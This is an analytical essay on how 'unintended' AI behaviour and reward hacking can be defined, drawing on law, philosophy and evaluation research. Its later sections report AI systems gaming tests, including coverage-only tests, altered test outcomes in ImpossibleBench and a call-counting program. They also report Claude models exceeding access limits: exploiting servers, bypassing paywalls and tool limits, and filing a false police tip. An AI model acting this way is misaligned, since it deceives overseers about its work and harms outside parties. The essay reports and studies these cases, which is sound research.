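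AI instructions raise similar disputes. Suppose a store tells its chatbot never to discuss competitors' products, and a parent asks whether a rival has recalled its child car seat. The chatbot should decline if it follows the text of the instruction. But the instruction was probably meant to avoid advertising for rivals, and a chatbot that follows that purpose should mention the recall. An evaluator who goes by the text will judge an answer disobedient, while one who goes by the purpose will judge a refusal too literal.

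*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) borrows two legal remedies for such disputes. Legislatures and agencies rewrite unclear rules, so the researchers built a process that revises a rule until a panel of AI interpreters disagrees less about how to apply it. Courts use canons, which are general principles for reading legal texts, so the researchers also gave the interpreters instructions for reading the rules. Both remedies made the panel's judgments more consistent on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations.

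Consistency is valuable because a developer can't train a model to follow a rule that means something different to each grader. But a panel can agree on a reading that the people who wrote the rule would reject. Revising the store's rule until everyone reads it as a ban on mentioning recalls would end the disagreement by adopting one side's reading. The researchers point out that legal systems have appeals courts that check how lower courts interpret rules, while developers have no comparable safeguard when they train models on written principles.

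### What the user wanted but did not say

The user's request has an advantage over a company document because it concerns the particular task. The user also usually benefits if the system gets the task right, and can often correct a misunderstanding. But requests are short, so evaluators judge the result against what the user meant as well as what the user wrote.

Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, express this idea in terms of reward functions. The user's *latent intent* includes the alternatives they have rejected and their reasons for rejecting them. The prompt leaves much of this out, but it is what the agent optimizes, so the prompt is the proxy reward and the latent intent is the true reward. For example, a user who wants reliable software asks an agent to maximize test coverage, the share of the code that tests run. The agent writes tests that run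 every line but check nothing. These tests satisfy the request without giving the user the reliability they wanted, and few programmers would defend them.

Belenky and colleagues overstate a theorem by Skalse and colleagues when they cite it as proof that a proxy is unhackable only if either the proxy or the true reward is constant. The theorem also allows an unhackable proxy that ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. A prompt that conveyed everything the user cared about would leave nothing to hack, although no real prompt comes close.

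The data in their study show how an imagined user can replace a real one. They trained a small network to detect hacks in Terminal-Wrench, a collection of recordings of AI agents doing command-line tasks. It caught 83 percent of the hacks at a setting that wrongly flagged 5 percent of the other runs. But in all 2,386 hacking runs they used, the agent had been instructed to hack. The makers of the collection added those instructions to get examples, then removed them from the recordings. These agents did what the people who wrote their prompts wanted. Their runs count as hacks only if we imagine a user who wrote the task description and nothing else.

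That is a reasonable way to build a detector, because real users do write such descriptions, but the detector learned the benchmark's labels rather than anyone's latent intent. It also relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the detector caught only about 9 percent of the hacks, and a version trained without reasoning caught 23 percent. The hacks that this version missed mostly consisted of ordinary file searches that looked the same as honest work.

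Latent intent also fails as a standard when the user wants something they shouldn't have. Suppose a restaurant owner asks an agent to get more five-star reviews and privately hopes it will invent some. If the latent intent is the true reward, inventing reviews is intended behavior, and an agent that emails past customers to ask for reviews has failed. Few people would accept that verdict, especially the diners who read the reviews.

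### What somebody would want on reflection

People also want things because they are misinformed. After a call from a supposed bank employee, a user may sincerely tell an assistant to transfer their savings to a "secure account". But if they knew that the caller was a thief, they would want the assistant to stop, so an assistant that questions the transfer serves them better than one that makes it. Looking at what a principal would want on reflection gives the right answer here because a single fact would change the user's mind, and almost anyone else's.

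The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an ambitious version of this standard in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). A powerful AI would act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Yudkowsky restricted this to wishes that would converge, conceding that some might not.

Even one person can reach different answers on reflection. Imagine a nurse who asks for help with a resignation letter. She would want to send it after a week with former colleagues who have left nursing, but she would want to stay after a week with patients she has helped. She could spend a week with each group, but the order might still matter, because the first week would affect how she experienced the second. The philosopher David Sobel made a related objection in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), arguing that there may be no single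 point of view from which a person can fully appreciate all the lives open to them.

This standard also gives a lot of power to whoever predicts the reflection. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot could always claim they will be grateful later. The prediction is safest when the user can confirm it within minutes, as the one on the phone with the thief could.

### How people ordinarily understand the instruction

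The ordinary meaning of an instruction doesn't depend on anyone's private thoughts. Users can rely on it without explaining themselves, and developers can test for it by asking people who know the language and the setting. If an American club secretary asks an assistant to table a proposal, the assistant should postpone it, because that is what "table" means in American English, and putting it at the top of the agenda would be a mistake.

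In Britain, however, tabling a proposal means putting it up for discussion. If a joint British and American committee gives the same instruction, its ordinary meaning depends on whose usage counts. The coding task with a faulty test raised the same problem, since programmers differ on how much authority a test has.

The ordinary meaning of a phrase is different from the literal meaning of each word. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a man who offered to trade a gun for cocaine had used a firearm in a drug crime. Scalia dissented, noting that someone who asks "Do you use a cane?" wants to know whether you walk with one, not whether you display your grandfather's cane in the hall. Textualism therefore doesn't require us to excuse a model that exploits the literal wording of a request. But the justices split six to three, which shows that fluent speakers can disagree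 about the ordinary meaning of even a common verb.

The legal scholar Kevin Tobia, in *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020), asked people whether various objects were vehicles and compared their answers with those suggested by dictionaries and large collections of text. The methods often gave different results, so evaluators who want to know how users understand an instruction should ask a sample of users rather than rely on a dictionary or their own intuition.

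### How contract law fills gaps

Contracts leave gaps too, and the law has several ways of filling them. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract that covers only part of what the parties care about. Contracts are incomplete because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time and money, and courts can't verify some of what matters.

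They discuss a robot that gets a reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward function doesn't mention vases. A human worker whose contract also doesn't mention vases would walk around it, because social norms and laws supplement the written terms. The worker knows that the employer, other people and, if necessary, a court would treat reasonable care as part of the job.

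On this view, a better reward function is only part of the solution. Economists have shown that when a contract rewards one task but another important task can't be measured, stronger rewards for the first can draw effort away from the second. If a school pays teachers by test scores, for example, they may put less effort into the rest of their work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that can fill gaps as the worker does, by working out what the surrounding community would expect.

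When a designer is silent, community expectations are a strong candidate for the standard of intended behavior. In the vase example, they give a clear answer that nearly everyone shares. But norms for jobs such as moving boxes developed over generations, and few exist for an agent that manages thousands of online accounts at once. A court can settle a new question because it hears both sides and its ruling binds them, whereas an agent has to predict that ruling on the spot, sometimes before any court has considered a similar case.

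The law sometimes fills a gap in a contract with a term the parties didn't intend. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner (1989), in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*, distinguish default rules that most parties would have chosen from *penalty defaults*, which at least one party would dislike. A penalty default gives that party a reason to speak up and write a different term. A rule that an agent must never delete files without explicit permission could work as a penalty default. Many users would be happy for the agent to clear out old downloads, but under the rule they have to say so. If the agent deletes the downloads without permission, it has broken the rule, even if this user wouldn't have minded.

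Courts can also decide a dispute without finding any shared meaning. In *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. International Sales Corp.* (1960), a Swiss buyer had ordered chicken and received old stewing hens instead of young birds for roasting and frying. The evidence about what "chicken" meant in the trade conflicted, and the buyer lost because, as the plaintiff, it had to prove the narrower meaning and hadn't. Evaluators who call a model's behavior gaming could accept a similar burden of proof and have to show that the instruction excluded what the model did. An ambiguous instruction would then count in the model's favor.

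### What is good for everyone affected

All the standards so far start from the people who build or use a system, or from the words they chose. But the diners who read the restaurant's invented reviews have an interest in honest ones, though they never instructed the agent. A standard that counts the interests of everyone affected easily explains why inventing reviews is wrong, which the owner's latent intent could not explain.

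In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) compares several things an AI system could be aligned with, including instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. A system that follows intentions avoids the errors of one that takes every instruction literally, but people can intend to harm others or themselves. People can also prefer something because they hold false beliefs or have learned to expect very little. Gabriel concludes that the main task is to find principles that people with different moral views could all accept as fair. Such principles might come from democratic procedures, from values that many traditions share (such as human rights), or from asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society.

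If Gabriel is right, a system can do exactly what its designers intended and still be misaligned. That is a strong reason not to treat intended behavior as the final standard for whether a system is good, but a weaker reason to stop using intention to label failures. A developer whose boat doesn't finish the race needs to know that its behavior departed from the plan, and that judgment depends little on whether the plan was fair.

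Interests are a poor standard when a system is supposed to take sides. A tenant who asks a chatbot for help negotiating the rent doesn't want it to give the landlord's income equal weight. People also disagree about how to weigh interests, as the public-health official and the politician did about the pandemic reward.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences leave out much of what people value, and that some values can't be placed on a single scale. They would instead align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and have everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards. In the tenant's case, a negotiator's standards would let the chatbot argue for the tenant but not invent a rival offer. This approach gives better verdicts than adding up everyone's preferences,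 and it explains why loyalty to the user has limits.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal works less well for new roles. A companion chatbot resembles a friend, an entertainer and a counselor, who have different duties when someone asks for praise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that people need to negotiate which duties apply to the chatbot. Until that happens, anyone who calls it sycophantic is judging it against a proposed role that others may reject.

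### "Unintended" in a company report and a draft law

Companies and legislators have started to use the word "unintended" for behavior that affects outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) introduces the term through four groups of examples. The standard differs from one group to the next:

| What Claude did | What it departed from |
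|---|---|
| Exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | The server owner's control over it |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website "when it should not have" | A norm about such forms |
| Worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee | The data owner's terms of access |
| Used URL shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool | The limits of its own tool |

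Only the last group mainly concerns a limit on Claude's own equipment. In the others, Claude disregarded the rules or interests of people outside the company, some of them at US government agencies. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. This was unintended by almost any standard, since nobody at Anthropic wanted it, no reasonable reading of a test would call for it, and it could have wasted detectives' time.

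The paid data is a harder case. A user who needed the figures might be glad to get them for free, so Claude could have served the user's latent intent. The action is unintended only if Anthropic's wishes or the data owner's terms take priority over that intent. That ranking is defensible, and a rule like Microsoft's would support it, but readers can't tell from the word "unintended" that someone has chosen a ranking.

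The ranking is clearer in Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of an earlier and more serious set of cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic called Claude's actions misaligned even though "the models never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given". Claude had instructions to carry out cyberattacks in those exercises. Researchers also altered one transcript to give stronger signs that the situation was real, and Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking. Claude was pursuing the assigned task, so its failure must have been to disregard a limit on the task or the interests of people outside it.

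Anthropic can use a loose term in a report meant to tell the public what happened, but a law that imposes liability needs a more exact one. The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act is a draft bill from two Democrats and a Republican in the US House of Representatives. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026) listed safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but did not mention liability for unintended actions. The sponsors released a discussion draft of the full text on December 2 (Targeted News Service). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this draft would make developers liable for "unintended actions their models take against third-parties", but do not say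 whose intention "unintended" refers to.

The answer could change who is liable. Consider three ways a law might define an unintended action and three things a model might do to a third party:

| What the model does | Developer did not intend it | User did not intend it | Neither intended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks into a rival's server because a user told it to, against the developer's rules | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
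| Gets past a paywall without asking a user who would have refused | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Secretly collects personal data because the developer trained it to | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

If liability depends on the developer's intention, developers are liable when users misuse their models. If the law instead requires that neither the developer nor the user intended the action, it covers only models that act on their own initiative. People who cause harm deliberately may still be liable under other laws.

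Using the company's published document to determine what the developer intended would solve part of this problem but create another. If a company forbade its models to harm anyone, nearly every harm would be unintended, and the company would therefore be responsible for it. A company that didn't mention paywalls in its document could argue that it had no intention either way. Lawmakers could prevent this by treating every action the developer didn't expressly authorize as unintended. This penalty default would give companies a reason to fill the gaps in their documents.

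Lawmakers could also leave intention out of liability. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, would make frontier AI developers strictly liable for catastrophic harms that their models cause. Victims would get a remedy "without proving negligence, defect, or absence of human control". A court would still have to decide whether the model caused the harm and whether the harm was catastrophic, but neither question depends on what anyone intended.

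For smaller harms, employment law offers another model. If a delivery driver speeds and hits a cyclist, the employer is usually liable, even if the company handbook forbids speeding. Courts consider whether the driver was doing the job at the time, rather than whether anyone wanted the driver to speed. Under the same test, responsibility for the paid data would depend on whether Claude was fetching it as part of its assigned work.

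## Is there a fact about what was intended in a case nobody foresaw?

Often there is, because people can intend something general without listing every case it covers. The purpose behind an instruction settles many cases that its author never imagined. But sometimes even the purpose doesn't settle the case. Then there is no fact about what was intended, and the designer has to make a new decision.

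What someone intended can be unclear even when nobody disputes whose intention counts. Suppose Mara builds a robot for her own home and tells it to keep the hallway floor clear. She means what she says, and nobody else has a say in what the robot should do. She trained it with shoes, bags and toys. Then her daughter draws on the floor in chalk, which Mara never considered, and the robot scrubs the drawing away. Did the robot do what Mara intended?

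### Plus and quus

A puzzle about arithmetic suggests that no fact could settle what was intended in a case nobody foresaw. The philosopher Saul Kripke presented the puzzle, without endorsing its conclusion, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following rules.

Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. They work out 68 + 57 and get 125. A sceptic tells them that the answer should be 5, because what they have always meant by "plus" is a different function, "quus":

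x quus y = x + y if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Plus and quus give the same result for every sum this person has ever done, so their past answers fit both. Their past thoughts fit both too, since nobody thinks through every sum in advance. The key step, which Sider quotes in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, is that Kripke had given himself "only a finite number of examples". The person could reply that they learned a general rule, such as counting two heaps together. But the sceptic can claim that by "count" they meant "quount", which differs from counting only for large heaps, and can reinterpret any further rule in the same way.

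According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic grants the person a perfect memory and full knowledge of their own mind. The problem is therefore that there seems to be no fact about what they meant, not that such a fact is hard to discover. A good answer must also show what the person *should* say when asked for 68 + 57, not just predict what they will say.

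The same argument applies to instructions and rewards. Everything Mara has said, thought and approved fits "keep the floor clear", but it also fits "keep the floor clear of everything except chalk". The argument applies even to a reward function in code, which can give every situation a score. Machines break down, and Kripke pointed out that what counts as a breakdown depends on what the designer meant the machine to compute.

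### Dispositions, natural concepts and shared practice

The most widely discussed reply appeals to *dispositions*, meaning how someone would respond in situations that haven't come up. On this view, the person meant plus because they would have given the sum if asked. Likewise, Mara intended whatever she would have said if asked about chalk drawings.

One objection is that a person's dispositions don't cover every case. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before taking them in, and a quus-like function could differ from addition only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn replies that a glass is fragile even on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian answered in 2015 that the glass would still be the same sort of object there, whereas a person who could add such numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. A person with that brain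 could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that is no evidence about their chances against him now.

A more ordinary gap in Mara's dispositions is that her answer might have depended on when she was asked, in which case there is no single answer she would have given. She might have said to leave the chalk if asked while her daughter was showing her the drawing, and to clean it if asked just before guests arrived.

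The other main objection is that people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19, and if their dispositions determine what they mean, 28 is correct. *The Rule-Following Considerations* (Boghossian, 1989) gives the example of a person who takes certain cows for horses on dark nights. On the simple dispositional view, this person means "horse or cow" by "horse" and has made no mistake.

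The evaluators fooled by the hovering robot hand made a similar mistake. They would presumably have approved the same trick again, so if they intended whatever they would approve, they intended the hand to hover.

A defender can say that only dispositions in good conditions count, such as when the evaluator has a clear view, but someone with a false belief about what magpies look like can still misidentify a bird in good light. Boghossian argues that the conditions would have to exclude endlessly many such beliefs, and that nobody could specify them without already using the notion of what a belief is about. This is a serious problem for a theory of what intentions are, but less serious for a developer, who can treat Mara's considered answer as good evidence of what she intended without claiming that her intention consists in it.

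David Lewis gave a different reply, based on the idea that some concepts are more natural than others. On his view, adding large numbers continues what a person did before in a way that quadding them does not, so addition is a better candidate for what the person intends. Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness could cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Critics also object that people usually know what they mean without comparing how natural the candidates are.

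Even if Lewis is right, naturalness only helps designers reject strange interpretations. It counts against "everything except chalk", but it gives no reason to prefer "free of obstacles" or "free of marks", since both are ordinary ways to understand a clear floor. The maze experiment raised the same difficulty with lines and yellow things.

Kripke suggests, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that we look at shared practice instead of looking for a fact about the individual. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, we can say that Jones means green by "green" if Jones uses the word as we do in enough cases. If a customer asks for five red apples and the grocer hands over five red apples, we can say that both mean five by "five". On this account, a person who has always lived alone has no standard they could fail to meet, because whatever seems right to them is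 right.

Blackburn objects that a community's past answers are finite too, so they also fit both plus and quus. Boghossian adds that a cow that one person mistakes for a horse could fool 17,000 people like them. If their agreement sets the standard, they can't all be wrong. Hiring more people to watch the robot hand through the same camera would have produced more agreement, but the hand still wouldn't have grasped anything.

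### Intentions that cover unimagined cases

Some philosophers think the sceptic is wrong to demand that meaning and intention be explained in terms of anything more basic, because both are real but have no such explanation. Kripke found it mysterious that a state of a finite mind could settle endlessly many cases. Boghossian replies that Kripke has only restated what it is for a thought to be general, and has given no reason to deny that such thoughts exist.

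Crispin Wright gives the example of a landowner who intends to prosecute anyone who trespasses. The intention applies to any person on any occasion, so it covers a trespasser who lands in a hot-air balloon, even if the landowner has never thought about balloons. People ordinarily understand intentions this way. On this understanding, the intention of the self-driving car's designers covers red school buses, even though they never discussed them.

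Wright still has to explain how people know what their own general intentions cover. He proposes that a person's best judgment about what they intend determines what they intend. His proposal gives Mara a good deal of authority if she can say immediately and sincerely that she meant obstacles, but it doesn't help if she looks at the smeared chalk, thinks about it and still has no view.

Kripke's puzzle is therefore a poor reason to doubt the failure labels in particular. If it showed that nobody can intend anything about a new case, it would also show that nobody means anything by "Canberra is the capital of Australia". Designers who accept that people mean things by what they say can also accept that many of their own intentions apply to cases they didn't consider. Mara's problem is different because two sensible readings of her instruction conflict, and she may never have chosen between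 them.

### Vehicles in the park

Lawyers know this milder problem well. In a 1957 Harvard lecture, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is unclear whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and airplanes. Hart said a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra of debatable cases".

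Hart later called this feature of rules *open texture*. *The Concept of Law* (1961) explains that lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are partly unsettled. Lawmakers who wanted a quiet park may never have considered whether to give up some quiet so that children can play with motorized toy cars. When the case arises, somebody has to choose, and the choice makes the original aim more definite.

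Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that even the easy cases depend on purpose. We know the rule forbids a noisy car because we can see roughly what the rule is for, and the car would be unwelcome whether the aim is quiet or pedestrian safety. Fuller then asked about a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, that some local patriots want to put on a pedestal as a memorial. It is as much a vehicle as any other truck, but keeping it out would do little for quiet or safety. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, describes Fuller as holding that a rule's language could never determine a legal outcome by itself.

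Another of Fuller's examples is a law against sleeping in railway stations. Police arrest a passenger who has dozed off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train, and a man who has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Fuller suggests that a judge could fine the man with the blanket, let the passenger go, and still be faithful to the law.

Purpose can therefore settle cases that nobody foresaw, and can even outweigh the wording. Its reach depends on how definite the purpose is. The next table compares three purposes that the park rule might have:

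| What someone brings into the park | If the rule is for quiet | If it is for safety | If it is for the park's appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A noisy car, driven on the paths | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |
| The truck on its pedestal | Allow | Allow | Depends on taste |
| A silent electric scooter, ridden fast | Allow | Forbid | Allow |
| A child's pedal car with a loud horn | Forbid | Allow | Allow |

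The noisy car is easy to decide because every likely purpose of the rule gives the same answer. Deciding about the scooter or the pedal car requires knowing which purpose the rule has, or which one matters more. Even the truck leaves some doubt. Its opponents in Fuller's story think the memorial is an eyesore, and they could reasonably argue that the rule excludes it if the rule were also meant to keep the park beautiful.

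The same comparison applies to one person's instruction. If Mara told the robot to keep the hallway clear because somebody had tripped over a shoe, there was already a fact about what she intended for the drawing. Chalk doesn't trip people, so the robot departed from what she intended. If she gave the instruction because she likes a spotless floor, the robot did what she intended. But she may have wanted both a safe hallway and a spotless one without ever asking herself whether a spotless floor matters more than her daughter's drawing. In that case, neither her wording nor her purpose settles what she intended.

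Mara can settle the question now by telling the robot to leave drawings alone, but, as with the maze agent, a later decision is a poor reason to call the earlier run a mistake. She may still have grounds for complaint, since a careful helper who was unsure would have waited, because Mara could clean the floor later but couldn't get the drawing back. That criticism relies on a norm about irreversible actions and doesn't assume that Mara had already made an unstated decision about chalk.

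### How a heart can fail

We can say that a heart that stops pumping has failed without believing that anybody designed it. This seems to be a counterexample to Kripke's remark about machines, which suggests that whether something has broken down always depends on what its designer intended. If biology has a standard of failure that needs no designer, perhaps that standard could also apply to cases that a designer's intentions don't cover.

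*Etiological* theories of function ground such standards in history. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed this into the *selected-effects* theory. In the version Buller states, a trait has the function of producing an effect if selection favored the trait over alternatives because it had produced that effect.

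Hearts pump blood and make thumping sounds. Ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, which helps explain why animals have hearts now. The sounds didn't contribute to this, so pumping is the heart's function and thumping is a side effect. On this theory, a diseased heart can malfunction because its function comes from its ancestry, not from what it can do today.

Paul Sheldon Davies argues that the theory can't do this. If the selected type consists of hearts that pump, a heart that can't pump isn't a member of that type, so it can't be a defective one. Defenders can reply that an organ is a heart because of its descent, whether or not it works. The reply is plausible, since biologists classify organs by descent in other cases too.

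*Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) gives the main rival account, in which functions explain how a larger system works. The heart's function is to pump because pumping contributes to circulation, whatever the heart's history. Cummins denies that what hearts do can explain why they exist, because what a heart does didn't cause it to be there. Selected-effects theorists answer that the pumping of *earlier* hearts helped cause later ones.

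Cummins illustrates the point with a stone that fell onto a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed. Local people have used the stone's shadow to tell the time for centuries. Telling the time is arguably its function, but nobody put the stone there for that reason. Cummins allows that regular use can give an object a function, as when someone uses a particular stone to sharpen knives.

This account has more trouble explaining malfunction. A heart that can't pump doesn't contribute to circulation, so we need another standard, such as what a typical heart does, to say that it should. A part's function also depends on which ability of the system we choose to explain. If we're explaining how doctors diagnose heart disease by listening, the heart's thumping has a function too. Many philosophers of biology accept both accounts for different purposes, but only the selected-effects account could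 provide a standard that doesn't depend on what an observer finds interesting.

### Did humans misgeneralize?

AI researchers often compare training with evolution. Langosco and colleagues note that evolution optimizes for genetic fitness, yet people tend to care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible. They argue that a difficult goal usually comes with simpler goals that correlate with it and are rewarded more often, and a learner may acquire those instead. This need not be a defect, since they cite Singh and colleagues (2010), who found that a learner with limited experience or computing power often earns more true reward if it trains on a proxy.

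The AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2023) argues in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* that "misgeneralization" is the wrong word for what happened when primates became intelligent and invented condoms. They never had a concept of fitness that they could extend incorrectly to a new situation, and they weren't aiming at fitness.

The same essay describes two AI systems that seem to make people happy during training. One has learned a faulty concept of happiness, and once it is powerful enough it locks people in cells and fills them with opiates. The other has a mixture of goals, none of them happiness, that happened to produce kind behavior in training, and the balance between them later breaks down. Soares thinks "misgeneralization" fits the second system even worse than the first, and worries that people who use the word will overlook how different the remedies are. Developers would have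 to correct the first system's concept of happiness, but they would have to get the second system to care about one thing in particular.

In a reply to Soares, a commenter defends the word "misgeneralization" because "mis" reflects the programmer's point of view. When software does Y instead of X, the programmer says it did the wrong thing, meaning wrong according to a specification, a plan or an idea in the programmer's head. Another commenter accepts this but finds the word unhelpful because it suggests that there is one natural, correct way to generalize. The second commenter tentatively suggests "malgeneralization", which would mean only that somebody dislikes the outcome.

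For AI systems, the first commenter is right. Soares's objection is about what happened inside the system, and the label can apply even if we don't know what that was, as with the coin agent.

Evolution has no programmer whose intentions a couple could go against by using condoms, so this defense doesn't cover the comparison with humans. Selected effects can't take the place of a programmer's intentions either. They give functions to particular traits, and perhaps sexual desire has the function of leading to children. But the desire isn't broken when contraception prevents that effect, just as a polar bear's white coat isn't broken when the bear stands on green grass. It also doesn't follow that a whole person has the function of maximizing descendants.

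The comparison is still a useful warning that optimizing for one thing can produce a creature that pursues another. But it can't show that there is a correct way to generalize from training when nobody has chosen one. One of the researchers behind the coin experiment conceded a related point in reply to Soares, calling it "generally sketchy to extend the reward function beyond the training distribution". Another commenter gives the example of a model trained to predict text written by humans, an objective that doesn't define a correct prediction where no human could have written anything.

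### Could training give an AI system a function?

Perhaps an AI system's training history could still give it functions, as ancestry gives a heart its function. A network doesn't have offspring during training, but *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* drops the requirement of reproduction. A trait need only have helped its bearer to be kept over others in a population. The computations inside a network might count as a population, since training strengthens those that lead to reward and weakens others, but it is debatable whether they are separate enough to compete. Evolutionary algorithms are a clearer case because they keep some candidate designs and discard the rest.

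Suppose, then, that training does supply functions. We can compare the verdicts with those based on what people wanted:

| System | What training favored | Why it did so | Verdict by selection history | Verdict by what people wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing boat | Circling in the lagoon | It earned points | Working | Failing |
| Evolved circuit | Picking up nearby radio signals | They scored as a steady rhythm | Working | Failing |
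| GPT-4o update | Flattering users | Users' ratings probably rewarded it | Working | Failing |
| Coin agent, after the coin moves | Running to the right | It led to the coin | Not achieving its selected effect | Failing |

The boat is the clearest example of the problem. Circling survived training because it scored points, so under the selected-effects theory scoring points is its function, and circling performs that function very well. If the boat left the lagoon to finish the race and scored less, that would be the failure under the theory. The same is true of any policy that training has shaped to exploit a faulty reward, because the reward selected the exploit.

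The theory works better for the coin agent, whose habit of running right no longer reliably has the effect that training selected it for. But "malfunction" may be too strong, since the habit is intact and only its surroundings have changed, as with the polar bear. Selection history can also leave the function unclear. Philosophers have long disputed whether the function of a frog's snapping tongue is to catch flies or to catch small dark moving things, which were usually the same in the frog's past. Similarly, if an agent has only ever reached yellow lines, it is unclear whether its function is to reach lines or to reach yellow things.

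Someone could look beyond the training run and include the developers' choices about which models to keep. If a company discards every model it catches cheating, honest work helps explain why the remaining models exist, and honesty starts to look like their function. But the company decides what counts as cheating, so this account of function still depends on the company's intentions. A model that cheats without being caught also survives, and by the same reasoning, avoiding detection could be one of its functions.

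## Can these failures be defined or counted without appeal to intention?

These failures can partly be defined or counted without appeal to intention. Training history is a poor substitute, since by that standard the circling boat works properly. Evaluators can instead specify a second reward, decide in advance which results count as cheating, require a solution to work on new inputs, check whether the system reported its work truthfully, or look for harm and broken rules. Each of these standards works for some cases, but each either misses failures that the four labels normally cover or relies on a decision by whoever wrote the test.

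The table applies these standards to four earlier cases. In the last one, the museum opens at nine, and the chatbot assigned this an 80 percent probability before a user said it opens at ten.

| Standard | Boat circles for points | Model edits the chess file | Maze agent takes the yellow gem | Chatbot switches to ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second reward, named in the label | Fails relative to finishing | Fails relative to winning by legal moves | Fails relative to lines, not relative to yellow things | Fails relative to the true hours, not relative to the user's approval |
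| A verdict built into the test | Fails if the author listed circling | Fails if the author listed editing | Fails if the author chose lines | Fails if the answer key has nine |
| Success on unseen inputs | Passes wherever targets reappear | Passes wherever the file is open to editing | No answer until someone defines success | Fails if the new questions have known answers |
| An honest report | No report to judge | Depends on what the model tells the user | No report to judge | Fails if it claims more certainty than it has |
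| No harm or broken rules affecting outsiders | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes unless others rely on the answer |

### Naming the second reward

The simplest change is to name the reference objective in the label. We can say that the boat hacked the game score relative to finishing the race, rather than just that it hacked its reward. In general, a system hacks R relative to R′ if it scores higher on R and lower on R′ than some alternative, such as the base policy. The formal definition already has this structure.

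This wording is always coherent, and it helps people who disagree. The public-health official and the politician could both accept that the pandemic agent hacked health and economic goals relative to a reward that includes political cost. But the label no longer implies that anything went wrong. A boat that finishes the race and skips targets hacks "finishing" relative to the score. Anyone who wants to call one boat a failure and the other a success also has to say which reward matters.

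Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, tried to justify their choice of true reward by consensus. Three reinforcement learning researchers and two people from industry proposed a true objective for each environment, then rated the proposals over three rounds until at least 80 percent of them agreed. For the simulated applications, they also played users, developers and business stakeholders to look for conflicts.

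Three experts labeled 2,156 training episodes as hacking or not. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.847, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This shows that people can apply an agreed objective consistently, but not that others would choose the same objective. The true objectives for the simulated robots, for example, included energy efficiency. A researcher who only wanted a robot to run as fast as possible would reject that objective and some of the labels that depend on it.

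### Building the verdict into the test

A test's author can decide beforehand which results count as cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes programming tasks from two established benchmarks and uses a language model to alter the tests so that they contradict the written task. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong output. In the "conflicting" version, a new test contradicts an existing one, so that, for instance, the same function must return both 4 and 5 for the same input. The researchers told models to follow the written task and not to modify the tests. A model that passes has presumably taken a forbidden shortcut, so the researchers use the pass rate as the cheating rate.

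OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, which involve fixing bugs in real software projects, and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. On one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, which ask for a single function, it passed only 2.9 percent. Some solutions are hard to explain as honest mistakes. In one, GPT-5 created a value that would compare as equal to any text. In another, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a program that counted how often a test had called it, so that it could give different answers to the same input.

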